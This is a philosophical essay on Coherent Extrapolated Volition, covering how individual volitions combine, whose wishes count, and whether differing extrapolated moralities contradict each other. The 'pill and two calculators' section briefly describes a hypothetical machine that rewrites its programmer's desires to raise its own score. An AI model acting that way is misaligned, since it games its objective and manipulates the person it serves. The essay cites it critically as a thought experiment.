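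Yudkowsky wanted a machine to measure spread and act cautiously where it was large. It should leave options open while people make decisions that could send them in different directions, and it should need much stronger grounds for pushing people towards a particular future than for warning them away from one. An 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't understand, would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's volition proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

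Such caution may be enough for someone building a machine. One defender of CEV imagines a thousand copies of a thoughtful person living together and discussing what to do until a large majority agrees. Slightly different versions of this procedure might well reach different answers, but the defender would be happy with a random one, since it would still be far better than a paperclip maximizer. It is harder to accept a random answer if extrapolated volition is supposed to define "right". Another commenter pointed out that our present idea of right might extend correctly in two ways, and that we might be unable to judge now which was better.

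Spread can arise without any difference between societies. Yudkowsky imagines educating Fred, the hunter-gatherer, until he can write the code for a safe AI, and adds that different "Everett branches" of Fred would probably write different AIs. Everett branches are the parallel histories that one interpretation of quantum mechanics describes. These Freds were all the same man, from the same society, when their education began.

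This affects what we can conclude if a Greek town and a modern one reach different answers. Suppose each town would end up with strong concern for strangers on half of the reasonable routes through the facts and arguments, and with weak concern on the other half. If each takes a route at random, they have an even chance of disagreeing. But if the Greek town reflected twice from the same starting point, taking a random route each time, its two answers would also have an even chance of disagreeing. A single disagreement between the towns would therefore not be evidence of how Greeks differ from us.

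If the Greek town instead reached strong concern on 10 per cent of its routes and the modern town on 90 per cent, the towns would disagree with a probability of 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while two attempts by the same town would disagree with a probability of only 0.18 (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Order effects alone can't produce this pattern if both towns start with the same motives and take the same range of routes. They could if the procedure followed each town's own customs about who speaks first, for example by hearing the old men first in one town and the young women first in the other.

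## From individual volitions to a society's volition

The two towns in the last example behaved like single people, each with one level of concern for strangers. A real town contains people who want different things, and it has no mind of its own that could learn facts or hear arguments. We can extrapolate its members, but we then need a *combination rule* to turn their many volitions into one. For a town of n people, the town's volition is

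C(E_1, E_2, …, E_n)

where each E is one member's extrapolated volition and C is the combination rule. Two towns can therefore differ because they have different mixtures of people or because they use different rules.

### Yudkowsky's account of coherence

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper describes a rule based on what he calls coherence, which increases as more people's extrapolated volitions agree on a wish, and as those people hold it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. Coherence decreases as more people disagree, though less so if their opposition contradicts itself. The rule is therefore not a majority vote, and a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent.

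Yudkowsky would rather warn people away from a future than push them towards one, and this applies to groups too. A machine would need more agreement to bring about an outcome, especially a very specific one, than to prevent it. Where people's wishes do not cohere, it would do nothing. Arbital gives the example of people who all want to stay alive but disagree about pizza toppings. The machine should protect their lives and let them choose the toppings. Yudkowsky has said that "coherent" applies even to one extrapolated person, so the machine should not choose for someone whose reflection could lead to several different conclusions.

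Yudkowsky expected some coherence because the wishes of people who hate each other conflict, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. His examples were Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, who hated each other, and Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone. This seems right, but two people who love everyone can still disagree about whether a father should save his daughter or two strangers' children.

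In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky was prepared to accept a finding that nothing coheres. He would have let designers try a few definitions of what people "want", but not search through many. The later Arbital article says that if volitions cohere nowhere, the designers probably picked a silly way to extrapolate them. But a designer who treats every failure as a mistake in the method will keep changing the method until people appear to agree.

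Counting strength of feeling protects minorities. Few people would gain much from hurting animals if a superintelligent machine could provide for them, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. But the same rule can give power to people with strong and terrible wishes. In a note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital article in 2023, he credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting such a case in a proposal by Nick Bostrom. Groups bargain over what to do, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person decides everything. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, the other 99 per cent can expect this from a failure to agree:

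0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

They would do slightly better with nothing, so the 1 per cent can demand the entire future in exchange for not making a hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start the bargaining from a random dictator.

Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky drops the 2004 rules about coherence from the starting design. He says he had confused a procedure for finding out what people want with a pleasant society for them to live in, and that the rules belonged mainly to the society. If designers built a requirement to compromise into the procedure, people would have to compromise about whether to keep it, and might never get rid of it. He wanted people to be able to rewrite the whole procedure if they agreed strongly enough.

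The paper does not give a definite rule for combining individual volitions, and without one, the CEV of archaic Greece has no definite content. We could let each society choose its own rule, but we would already need a rule to work out what that society would choose.

### Three kinds of people in two towns

Stuart Armstrong complains in *CEV-inspired models* that people argue about CEV without explicit models. He thinks even bad models would help, because we could see what they predict and improve them. Here is a simple one.

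Towns X and Y are deciding whether to hold public fights with blunted swords. Everyone in both towns has full information, has heard every correct argument and has finished reflecting. The towns contain only three kinds of people. Glory-seekers want the fights because they admire courage, spectators want them because they enjoy watching, and objectors think the fights degrade everyone involved. X has 60 per cent glory-seekers, 30 per cent spectators and 10 per cent objectors. In Y, the shares are 20, 30 and 50 per cent respectively.

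Suppose a town wants something only if at least two-thirds of its people do. X endorses the fights by 90 to 10. Y splits 50 to 50, so it has no collective volition about them. Yet for every person in X, someone in Y has exactly the same extrapolated volition.

We can account for strength of feeling by giving each objector more weight than each supporter. A town's answer is now yes if supporters have at least two-thirds of the total weight, and no if objectors do. Otherwise, the town has no answer.

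| Weight of one objector | Support in X | X's answer | Support in Y | Y's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes | 50% | None |
| 3 | 75% | Yes | 25% | No |
| 5 | 64% | None | 17% | No |
| 20 | 31% | No | 5% | No |

The towns contradict each other if an objector counts three times as much as a supporter, but agree if the ratio is twenty to one. To apply the rule to real people, we would have to compare one person's disgust with another's enjoyment, and it isn't clear what units to use.

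Y's answer changes again if we follow Yudkowsky and make it easier to prevent things. Suppose one-third of a town can block a practice. Y then forbids the fights even with equal weights. The original rule gave no answer in that case, so a machine would have left things as they were, and Y would have had fights every summer only if it already held them.

Y's answer can also change without anyone changing their mind. If half of its objectors move away, 50 of the remaining 75 people support the fights. That is exactly two-thirds, so Y endorses them.

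A participant in one online discussion asked whether two people from the same culture would end up with more similar preferences than two people from distant cultures. In this example they often would not, because a glory-seeker in X agrees with every glory-seeker in Y and disagrees with the objectors in X. If human societies are like this, then even if the Greeks' volition differs from ours, it could be misleading to say that Greeks want different things from us.

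Sometimes the mix of people does not determine the answer either. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) uses a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to argue that human preferences do not combine into a coherent social goal. Arrow considered rules for combining individuals' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He proved that no such rule can handle every possible set of rankings while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options without regard to a third, and not simply following one person.

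Two towns with identical people and the same majority rule could build different things because they held their votes in a different order. For example, if a third of the people in each town rank a temple first, baths second and a granary third, another third could rank them baths, granary, temple, and the last third granary, temple, baths. Two-thirds would then prefer the temple to the baths, two-thirds the baths to the granary, and two-thirds the granary to the temple. If one town first votes between the temple and the baths, the temple wins and then loses to the granary. If the other first votes between the baths and the granary, the baths win and then lose to the temple.

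This doesn't show that CEV is impossible. Arrow's theorem is about rankings, whereas Yudkowsky's account also uses the strength of people's wishes and allows for no answer. The result for this town might be that it has no collective preference among the three buildings. The paper notes that human welfare has increased over time without a coherent social goal.

### Combining before extrapolating

Yudkowsky's procedure extrapolates individuals' volitions and then looks for what the results have in common. Armstrong, in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, thinks it would be much better to combine people's volitions first and extrapolate the result. He considers a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a Marxist and a libertarian. We can infer very little from their ideologies about how they treat people day to day, since any of them might be rude or kind. We can infer more about how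 each would vote, and most about how each would redesign the universe if given complete power, where the result would usually be paradise for one and hell for the others. Armstrong writes that "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes", because extrapolation depends on what sort of people they wish they were, which pushes them towards the questions that divide them most.

The same people, given the same facts and arguments, can put a different value first depending on whether they reflect before or after their views are combined. In one version of the duelling example, reflection moved any weight on honour above 0.5 towards 0.8 and any weight below 0.5 towards 0.2. Suppose three people start at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and the combination rule takes their average. If they reflect first, they end at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, and the average is 0.4, which puts safety first. If we average first,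 we get about 0.57, which reflection then moves to 0.8, putting honour first.

One reply to Armstrong was that extrapolation need not push people towards their ideologies. We could model what the Christian would choose in concrete situations if they expected the same consequences as the machine does, rather than tell them that God does not exist and record a furious argument. The person who suggested this was still unsure how much weight to give to people's stated decisions and how much to their urges.

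Another commenter was less hopeful that extrapolation would bring people together, and parodied the idea. In the parody, people disagree with the commenter's ideology only because they had deprived childhoods, haven't learned the necessary maths or have neuroses, so of course they will get over it.

Armstrong's order, combining volitions first and extrapolating second, also has difficulties. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that social pressure can quickly make people behave alike, while their values change much more slowly. Combining first may therefore preserve an agreement that people keep up only because their neighbours are watching. In a Greek town where hardly anyone had thought of abolishing slavery, the combined volition would start out in favour of it, and people who would have turned against it after a year's thought would have had no chance to do so before their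 volitions were combined. It is also hard to see how to extrapolate an average. Priam could move Achilles by making him think of his father, but an average of several people has no personal memories to appeal to.

### Growing up together or apart

The clause "had grown up farther together" lets people influence one another during the extrapolation. This can make the members of a society more alike without making two societies more alike.

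Suppose towns X and Y each have two members, and conversation moves everyone to their own town's average. The two people in X start with weights on honour of 0.6 and 0.8 and both end at 0.7, while the two in Y start at 0.2 and 0.4 and both end at 0.3. The person who started at 0.6 and the person who started at 0.4 were originally as close to each other as to their own neighbours. Each now agrees with their neighbour, but the gap between the two of them has grown from 0.2 to 0.4. If all four had grown up in one town, they would all have ended at 0.5.

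Conversation doesn't always produce an average, either. If X and Y became more extreme, as the groups in the Colorado experiment did, the gap between them would widen further.

If we extrapolate two societies together, the larger one has more influence on the result. If 900 people start at 0.7 and 100 start at 0.3, the average is 0.66, so the larger group moves by 0.04 and the smaller group by 0.36. An archaic Greek town that grew up together with everyone alive today would hardly change the average, so the Greeks would end up agreeing with us almost whatever they had wanted at the start.

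In an online discussion about which people CEV should start from, someone predicted that modern Westerners would hate the CEV of Europeans alive in 1300. Another participant hoped for an extrapolation so thorough that the period people came from would hardly matter. One argument for that hope was that social and technological change had led from ancient Greek values to ours, so a procedure that included social influence might lead the Greeks to our values too. The person who made this argument acknowledged that it assumes history could have gone only one way and allows some very unpleasant kinds of social influence.

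A machine would also have to predict how people would influence one another, and it might overestimate how much they would agree. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares human deliberation with simulations in which AI models take on people's beliefs, and finds that the simulated groups ended in agreement too often. The paper warns that such simulations could hide minority views, though it leaves open whether they would err in the same direction on questions of taste or judgment. Yudkowsky imagined a far more detailed model of each mind, but a machine that extrapolated the Greeks with this kind of bias could still report that they agreed about slavery when half of them would have kept arguing.

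### Whose volition should be used

Before we can work out a Greek town's volition, we have to decide who belongs to the town. Suppose it has 70 free people and 30 slaves and that, even after extrapolation, every free person would want to keep slavery and every slave would want to end it. If we count only the free, the town is unanimous. If we count everyone equally, 70 per cent support slavery, which still passes a two-thirds rule. But if we also weigh strength of feeling, support falls to 66.0 per cent, just below two-thirds, even if the slaves care only a fifth more than the free people do, and they would almost certainly care more than that.

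Yudkowsky wanted to start with everyone alive today and let their volitions determine whether to include anyone else, such as chimpanzees. He strongly disliked the idea of giving extra weight to the wise and kind, because somebody would first have to decide who they were. He knew that counting everyone was risky. If only 20 per cent of people cared about fairness, the other 80 per cent might let anyone create and torture conscious beings on a computer, or vote to exclude the 20 per cent. He refused to build in a rule against this, because a designer who adjusts the procedure until it gives the right answer has taken the decision away from humanity.

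A participant in a later online exchange preferred to avoid the risk, and proposed extrapolating only a thousand to a million people whose outlook on life was fairly similar to the participant's own. Yudkowsky answered that a plan for a powerful machine must be one that would have turned out well if Archimedes of Syracuse had been able to build it. Archimedes, who helped defend his city against the Romans in the third century BC, might well have believed that the fate of humanity depended on whether the machine extrapolated Syracuse or Rome. Yudkowsky asked whether his reader could remember, without looking them up, the great philosophical differences between the two.

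This is a good warning against overrating the quarrels of one's own time. But we have forgotten a great deal that mattered, and extrapolation would not necessarily have removed the differences that few of us can now name. Syracuse and Rome also both kept slaves, so even if their volitions would have agreed with each other, we could not infer that either would have agreed with ours.

In another discussion, the participant who wanted a small group argued that we lose nothing by including fewer people if the result hardly depends on whom we include, and that we gain if including more people would make the result worse by our standards. Either way, it seems we should leave the others out. When Yudkowsky suggested looking for a way to extrapolate people that would wash out superstition, the participant compared this to washing a shirt with a dirty nappy and then looking for a better detergent.

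But Archimedes and the Romans could each have used the same argument to exclude the other. Suppose each side values a future based on its own volition alone at 1, one based on both volitions at 0.8, and one based only on the other side's at 0. Suppose also that each has an even chance of building the machine first. Each side can expect 0.5 if whoever builds it will exclude the other, and 0.8 if whoever builds it will include both. Before they know who will build it first, both should therefore prefer a rule of including everyone. Once Archimedes has the machine, however, he can gain 0.2 by breaking that rule.

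Arbital therefore presents CEV as something people can agree on in advance. Alice may expect her extrapolated volition to differ from Bob's, but she will find it hard to persuade Carol that the machine should follow Alice's alone. Using everyone's is an obvious compromise. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky makes much the same argument using the example of programmers from al-Qaeda. They could not expect him to follow advice to extrapolate only Muslims, so their best advice to him would be to include the whole world. By the same reasoning, they should follow that advice themselves.

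But the value of the bargain depends on how much people's volitions would agree. If Archimedes valued the shared future at only 0.4, he would do better to take an even chance of getting everything he wanted. The argument for including everyone therefore depends on a fair amount of agreement, so it can't also be evidence that everyone would converge.

The small group's defenders also argued on practical grounds that programmers could study a few minds in detail and test the procedure on them, which they couldn't do with billions. A critic replied that if a small sample were the best way to estimate what humanity wants, even a moderately competent machine would find that method itself. A defender answered that the machine would be relying on instructions people had written, and that bad instructions might lead it to a bad result it would have no reason to correct.

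As a compromise, Yudkowsky suggested including everyone but filtering their volitions. The machine would check whether a person's extrapolated volition would take account of another human being who unconditionally took account of theirs. This would exclude volitions that were perfectly selfish, and those of people who would still want unbelievers to burn after learning that there was no God. He admitted that it was something of a hack. In the Greek case, if extrapolated slave-owners would ignore the wishes of slaves who were willing to respect theirs, the filter would remove the owners' volitions, and the town might then turn against slavery without any change in what the owners wanted.

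### Proposals that do without a shared answer

Some recent papers on AI avoid assuming that reflection would lead people to agree. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, call that assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence and cite Yudkowsky's 2004 paper as work that seems to rely on it. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry. As in their 2024 paper, they rely instead on ways of settling conflicts. Under their approach, communities would adapt AI systems to their own norms, and many overlapping bodies would share authority over those systems.

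The comparison with geometry shows that we can plan without assuming convergence, but it isn't evidence against convergence. Leibo and colleagues add that some disagreements seem to persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. That is a reasonable basis for planning, though nobody has yet had as much of these as an extrapolated person would.

Their approach also needs a combination rule. They mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The baker and the couple belong to different communities, so somebody has to decide whose norm applies. If a court decides, it is combining the two sides' wishes by its own rule.

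A commenter on Armstrong's essay had suggested something similar, a separate CEV for each community. Another replied that if this turned out to be a terrible idea, we might have no way to undo it. Yudkowsky had given the same reason for starting with one volition for everybody. People who start by deciding collectively can later choose to separate, but separate communities may have no procedure for reuniting. Leibo and colleagues want their arrangements to keep adapting, which may make them easier to undo.

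In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should help people flourish. They contrast their approach with CEV because they don't assume that human flourishing has one coherent end point. They note that disagreements between reasonable communities "don't reliably converge", and they too would spread authority widely. But they also want to favour values that leave room for liberty and pluralism, though they acknowledge that some traditions rank these below collective stability. A town that put the glory of the city before individual liberty could fairly object that this rule gave its wishes less weight than ours.

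Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, prefer a fixed minimum standard, under which an AI should be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. Beyond that, it can adapt to what different people value. They argue that CEV already needs part of this standard, because working out what we would want if we "knew more" and "thought faster" requires accuracy and competence. Unlike CEV, their proposal lets no volition override the standard, so their AI would not deceive people even if an idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, whereas a machine following CEV would.

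Such a machine could not tell a Greek owner that his slaves were happy when they weren't, but it is less clear whether it would object to his owning them. Kazeev and Phan use "the rule of law" to mean that rules are predictable and apply to everyone in the same way, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem. A town's courts could apply a law of slavery predictably.

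## Whether two differing volitions would contradict each other

Suppose after extrapolation a Greek town still wants to keep its slaves, and a modern town still wants nobody to own any, even though everyone in both towns knows the same facts and has heard the same correct arguments. Someone from the Greek town says keeping slaves is not wrong, and someone from the modern town says it is. The reader who raised the question in 2012 asked whether the two would then have to agree to disagree. The reader also asked whether, if morality depended on what people want, they could still reasonably ask if their own wants were good or bad.

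People disagree when they give different answers to the same question. If the Greek means something different by "wrong" than we do, he is answering a different question, and his answer may be as true as ours. But he wants to keep the slaves and we want to free them, so it would be odd to conclude that we have no dispute.

### The pill and the two calculators

The philosopher Toby Ord once summarized Yudkowsky's theory as the claim that "I should do X" means I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), and his reason also answers the reader's second worry. He imagines a machine that tries to give its programmer whatever the programmer wants. The programmer weakly desires something scarce, and supplying 20 units of it would give the machine a score of 20. But the machine could alter the programmer to strongly desire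 something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and score 60 by supplying 30 units. So it alters the programmer and supplies the iron. Hardly anyone would call this a good outcome, although the programmer now has what he wants.

Yudkowsky then compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, an ordinary calculator computes 2 + 3, and a faulty part could make it give a wrong answer. The other calculator computes what it will display in response to those keys, so if it displays 7, then 7 is correct. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the ordinary calculator. They ask how to keep their friends from getting hurt, how everyone can have more fun, and perhaps a thousand other things. They can't write the whole question down, and they can get the answer wrong.

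On this view, the word "right" as you use it today refers to the result of extrapolating you as you are today:

R = E(m_today, F, A, r)

If you took a pill that made you want to kill people, extrapolating your volition might give a different result, but R would stay the same. If killing is wrong according to R, you can truly say that killing would still be wrong after you had taken the pill, and that you would have stopped wanting to do what is right. Philosophers call a term a *rigid designator* if it keeps the same reference even when we use it to talk about imagined circumstances.

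The reader can still ask whether a want is good, because R may reject it. But some wants do affect what is right for the person who has them. In the discussion of *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* (2008), Yudkowsky considers someone who picks an ice cream because they like walnuts more than almonds. If they came to prefer almonds, it would be right for them to pick the one with almonds. He calls this a personal preference. Killing is different because coming to want it would not make it right.

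The Greek can reason in the same way. If we tell him that he would have opposed slavery had he grown up among us, he can answer that our upbringing would have acted like the pill and stopped him from wanting what is right. We would say much the same about growing up in his town. If the reference of "right" is fixed, neither side's morality changes when we imagine its members changing, but the two sides may still refer to different things.

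### Sally and Bob

Yudkowsky accepts this. After a commenter called Roko complained that Yudkowsky had defined about six billion rightnesses, one for each person on the planet, he told Roko that his theory of ethics is "real and objective, just not universal".

The philosopher Richard Chappell made the objection more precise in the same discussion. When Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't, they disagree. But if Bob's word "wrong" refers to the norms of Bob's morality, his claim is true as long as those norms prohibit abortion, and Sally has no reason to deny that they do. If she is talking about her own norms, she has changed the subject. Since people do disagree about morality, Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky must have analysed something other than morality.

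Yudkowsky replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that two people disagree when they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them could be wrong about it. He thought Chappell had overlooked how easily Bob could be wrong about his own morality. Bob's morality, in this sense, is what extrapolation would make of his motives, not his present opinions. Bob may falsely believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world, or that God's word determines what is right and God has prohibited abortion in the Bible. Yudkowsky considered the second mistake more damaging because it leads Bob more generally to adopt moral rules that he would not adopt if he knew what the universe was really like.

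Sally might know something about Bob's morality that Bob doesn't, but Yudkowsky thinks she means more than that. He writes a dialogue in which the two explain themselves with unrealistic sophistication. Each thinks most human beings would come to agree with them after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments. They therefore treat "Is abortion wrong?" as one question for both of them until they have reason to think otherwise. Sally points out that they might be mistaken about this, since neither can tell by introspection what "wrong" refers to.

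What Bob and Sally say could then be true or false in four combinations, depending on what their extrapolated volitions would be:

| Bob's extrapolated volition | Sally's extrapolated volition | Bob: "Abortion is wrong" | Sally: "Abortion is not wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibits it | Prohibits it | True | False |
| Permits it | Permits it | False | True |
| Prohibits it | Permits it | True | True |
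| Permits it | Prohibits it | False | False |

Suppose Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If their extrapolated volitions agree, one of them is mistaken, as in any ordinary disagreement. If Bob's volition prohibits abortion and Sally's permits it, both have spoken truly, and their only mistake is to think they have contradicted each other. If Bob's permits it and Sally's prohibits it, both are wrong about their own morality. With enough reflection they would switch sides, and they still wouldn't contradict each other.

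In the dialogue, Bob says he would keep treating morality as shared if their meanings matched to the third decimal place, or if they were similar enough to give the same answer about abortion. But a match to the third decimal place is not always enough, because two societies on opposite sides of the threshold in the duelling example would want different things no matter how close their weights on honour were.

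Yudkowsky also applies the idea to psychopaths. In his view, a psychopath shares our moral frame of reference if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about other people. This cure doesn't change what "right" refers to when the psychopath uses the word, just as the pill that makes you want to kill doesn't change what it refers to when you use it. If he would choose the cure, his present motives already lead to caring about others, so he may mean the same thing by "wrong" as we do. But if he would take the cure only because people who care about others are less likely to go to prison, his choice would show only that he wants to stay out of prison.

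One reader complained that Yudkowsky's remarks about psychopaths came close to defining human morality so that no exception could count against it, but the test does allow exceptions. If a fully informed psychopath refused the pill, Yudkowsky would have to say that the psychopath's "wrong" and ours refer to different things.

### Moral Twin Earth

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before Yudkowsky. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. M. Hare argued in 1952 that groups of people could apply "good" to very different things, by very different criteria, and all still use it to commend. Hare thought these groups would be in a genuine moral dispute even though the word could not refer to a single property for all of them. The Greek word *agathos* may be an example, if Homer's characters used it to praise high birth and success in war where we would praise kindness.

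A believer in objective moral truth can reply that people may refer to the same thing while making many mistakes about it. The philosopher Richard Boyd defended this reply with a causal theory of reference, on which a moral word refers to whatever property regulates our use of it. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives a simple version of the theory. If our praise and blame are regulated by whether an act maximises happiness, then "right" refers to maximising happiness, even if we often misjudge which acts do so.

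Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered Boyd by imagining a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do. They use these words to decide how to act, and they are generally motivated to do what they call right. But their use of "right" depends on whether an act satisfies certain duties, while ours is assumed to depend on whether it maximises happiness. If someone could save five people by killing one, we would say that doing so is right, and they would say it is wrong. On Boyd's theory, both statements could be true, because the words refer to different properties. Horgan and Timmons think we would still have a real moral disagreement.

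The name comes from an earlier thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, about a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Once we learned this, we would just say that the inhabitants use the word "water" for something else, rather than argue with them over whether their lakes really contain water. It seems much less satisfying to say the same about the word "right".

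Freiman, in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, notes that the argument also threatens theories on which value depends on how people are disposed to respond. Extrapolated volition is one such theory. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* objects to Sean Holland's extension of the argument to such theories because it depends on one that ties moral value directly to people's responses. Yudkowsky's theory ties them less directly, since long reflection comes in between. But if our reflection ended with maximising happiness and theirs with doing one's duty, his theory would also give the two peoples different meanings for "right".

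Philosophers dispute how much weight to give our intuition that the two peoples disagree. In 2013 Jorn Sonderholm argued that such intuitions are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Yudkowsky could explain them as a reasonable but false assumption. When strangers use a word to decide how to live, we assume they are asking the same question as us, just as Sally and Bob do. A commenter on *Inseparably Right* compared moral arguments to two children arguing over whether strawberry or chocolate ice cream is better. The children think they disagree because they falsely believe that one flavour is better as a deep fact about the universe.

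In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky separates this kind of dispute from ordinary mistakes about fairness. People might divide a pie wrongly because they think there are two pies or that one claimant has no feelings. They might also draw the wrong conclusion from their own principles. For example, someone who believes in equal shares might insist on splitting a pie that can keep only one of three starving people alive, even though their own principles favour drawing lots. But if two people use "fair" for different standards, Yudkowsky says they merely want different things.

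This explanation is more plausible if the people of both planets have finished reflecting. They would then know exactly what each other's words refer to, and it would be strange for either side to insist that the other had made a mistake. But they would still be in conflict if they had to decide together whether to kill one person to save five.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that this practical conflict is what matters. An expert who knew everything about the meanings of words could not settle it by telling us what "ought" refers to. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might know both what he ought to do and what he "ought" to do in the local sense. He ought to follow the first, and in the local sense he "ought" to follow the second, so he still has to decide whether to kill the one.

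Yudkowsky would probably answer that the visitor's question is either easy or confused. He argues in *Inseparably Right* that every use of "should" already contains a standard, so a visitor who asks which standard he *should* follow has already picked one. This is a fair answer for a single person, whose own motives will move him one way or the other, but it doesn't help two peoples who have to decide together, because they share no motives that would settle the decision.

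### What each view costs

*Relativists* such as Gilbert Harman think the truth of a moral claim depends on somebody's standards. On a simple version of relativism, someone who calls an act right is saying roughly that their own standards permit it. Two Greeks with the same standards can then contradict each other, but a Greek and a modern person with different standards cannot. Yudkowsky denies that he is a relativist. Asked why children should live, he will say that they should be happy and have fun, without mentioning what human beings want. But his theory also implies that the Greek and the modern person cannot contradict each other.

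Harman's own view also limits whom we can criticise. As Smith describes it, people have moral obligations only if they share with us an intention to cooperate. If the Greek slave-owner doesn't share that intention, we can't say that he has an obligation to free anybody. Smith objects that this would excuse selfish people powerful enough to need nobody's cooperation. Yudkowsky's theory avoids this problem because the owner's conduct can be wrong, in our sense of the word, whether or not he cares that it is.

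Another kind of relativist holds that we and the Greek are talking about the same claim, but that its truth depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. "Slavery is wrong" is then true by our standards and false by his. When he denies it he contradicts us, and nobody assessing the two statements has to accept both. But it is hard to see why he should mind that we call his denial false, since it is still true by his standards.

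Smith's 1994 theory lets everyone talk about the same thing, but it sets a much stricter requirement. Nothing is desirable unless all possible ideal reasoners would come to desire it. Agreement among everyone who actually exists would not be enough. They might all want the world to contain as much pleasure as possible, but other people could have existed who all wanted something different. If actual agreement were enough, what is desirable would depend on who happened to exist, and Smith wanted to rule out this kind of relativism.

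A single coherent Caligula, even an imaginary one, could then keep cruelty from being undesirable for anyone. Chris Zarpentine uses psychological research on real psychopaths to dispute Smith's claim that moral requirements are requirements of reason. Because Smith's own argument for convergence failed, he is not surprised that some philosophers accept *error theory*, the view that moral claims are false. If they are right, we are mistaken when we say that slavery is wrong, and so is the Greek if he says that he has a right to his slaves.

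We could ask for convergence only among human beings, as David Lewis did when he hoped that "we" could mean all mankind. That would exclude paperclip maximisers and imaginary emperors. But if the Greek town would really go on wanting slaves, its slave-owners' refusal to agree would be enough to stop slavery from being wrong.

"Right" might instead refer to the extrapolated volition of the speaker's own society. Sally and Bob could then contradict each other whenever they belonged to the same society. But a woman in the Greek town might condemn slavery however long she reflected, while the town's combined volition supported it. Her claim that slavery is wrong would then be false, and the slave-owners could correctly tell her so. Its truth would also depend on which group counted as her society, since she is a member of her town, a Greek and a human being.

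The remaining possibility is that people can disagree without contradicting each other. In 1944 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson argued that moral disagreement is at least partly a clash of attitudes. We and the Greek want things that cannot both happen, which is enough for a dispute whatever our words refer to. Hare similarly thought of moral disagreements as clashes of commands. This explains why we would feel opposed to the people of Moral Twin Earth even after learning what they mean by "right".

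A clash of wants isn't always a moral disagreement, however. Two merchants who want the same jar of oil may agree about who ought to get it. To explain moral disagreement as a clash of wants, we would have to say that moral attitudes are of a special kind, perhaps attitudes about how everyone is to behave. We also can't tell from the clash whether either side is correct. Someone who thinks moral claims can be true may still use this explanation, as Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit have pointed out, because moral beliefs usually come with attitudes. But then the theory of moral truth no longer explains by itself why people feel that they disagree.

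Some philosophers suggest that the two sides disagree about which property the word "right" should refer to. But a Greek and a modern person may also mean different things by this "should", in which case they would still not contradict each other.

It seems best to combine Yudkowsky's account of what the words refer to with Stevenson's account of the conflict when two towns have finished extrapolating. Each town says something true about slavery, and each wants something the other would prevent. This conclusion would be premature for people who have not finished, such as Sally and Bob, because either may be wrong about what they would want once they had finished.

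### When the two towns meet

Many differences between people don't need to be resolved. In the rerun of *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a participant imagines Bob as a family man and Sally as an athlete. Bob and Sally can agree that he should go to his sister's concert tonight and that she should exercise rather than help plan her brother's wedding, but the participant thinks differing ideals of justice would be a real disagreement. Similarly, a modern town might let its neighbours continue their sword fights, but it could not so easily ignore a slave who escaped from the Greek town and asked for shelter, with her owner following to take her back.

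Whether to tolerate slavery is itself a moral question, and we answer it by our own standards, so relativism doesn't require us to tolerate the owner's customs. If our word "wrong" covers slavery everywhere, we ought to shelter her, and learning that the owner speaks truly in his own sense of the word gives us no reason to hand her over. The same holds if "wrong" refers to our own society's volition.

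Error theory wouldn't make it right to tolerate the owner either. If nothing is right or wrong, we can still want her to be free and act on that. A follower of Stevenson would normally advise us to argue with the owner to try to change his attitudes. But the owner has already heard every correct argument, so we would have to bargain with him, use force or leave him alone.

Two sides can strike a bargain without meaning the same thing by "wrong". If a captive's owner would accept any price above 10 silver coins and we would pay up to 50, both sides are better off if we pay him 30 and the captive goes free. But the payment might encourage his town to capture more people, so we might do better to offer the town trade on condition that it takes no more captives. The town could accept that condition purely for the sake of the trade.

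Yudkowsky gives a more general reason for compromise. Roko objected that nobody could produce a notion of rightness that everyone on the planet agrees with. Yudkowsky replied that CEV is meant for "not being a jerk", or not taking over the world, as far as possible, rather than for producing such a notion. A builder could give weight to the Greeks' volitions while thinking that what they want is wrong. But this reason comes from the builder's own values. The Greeks would need their own reason to give weight to ours, such as the fear that we might build the machine first.

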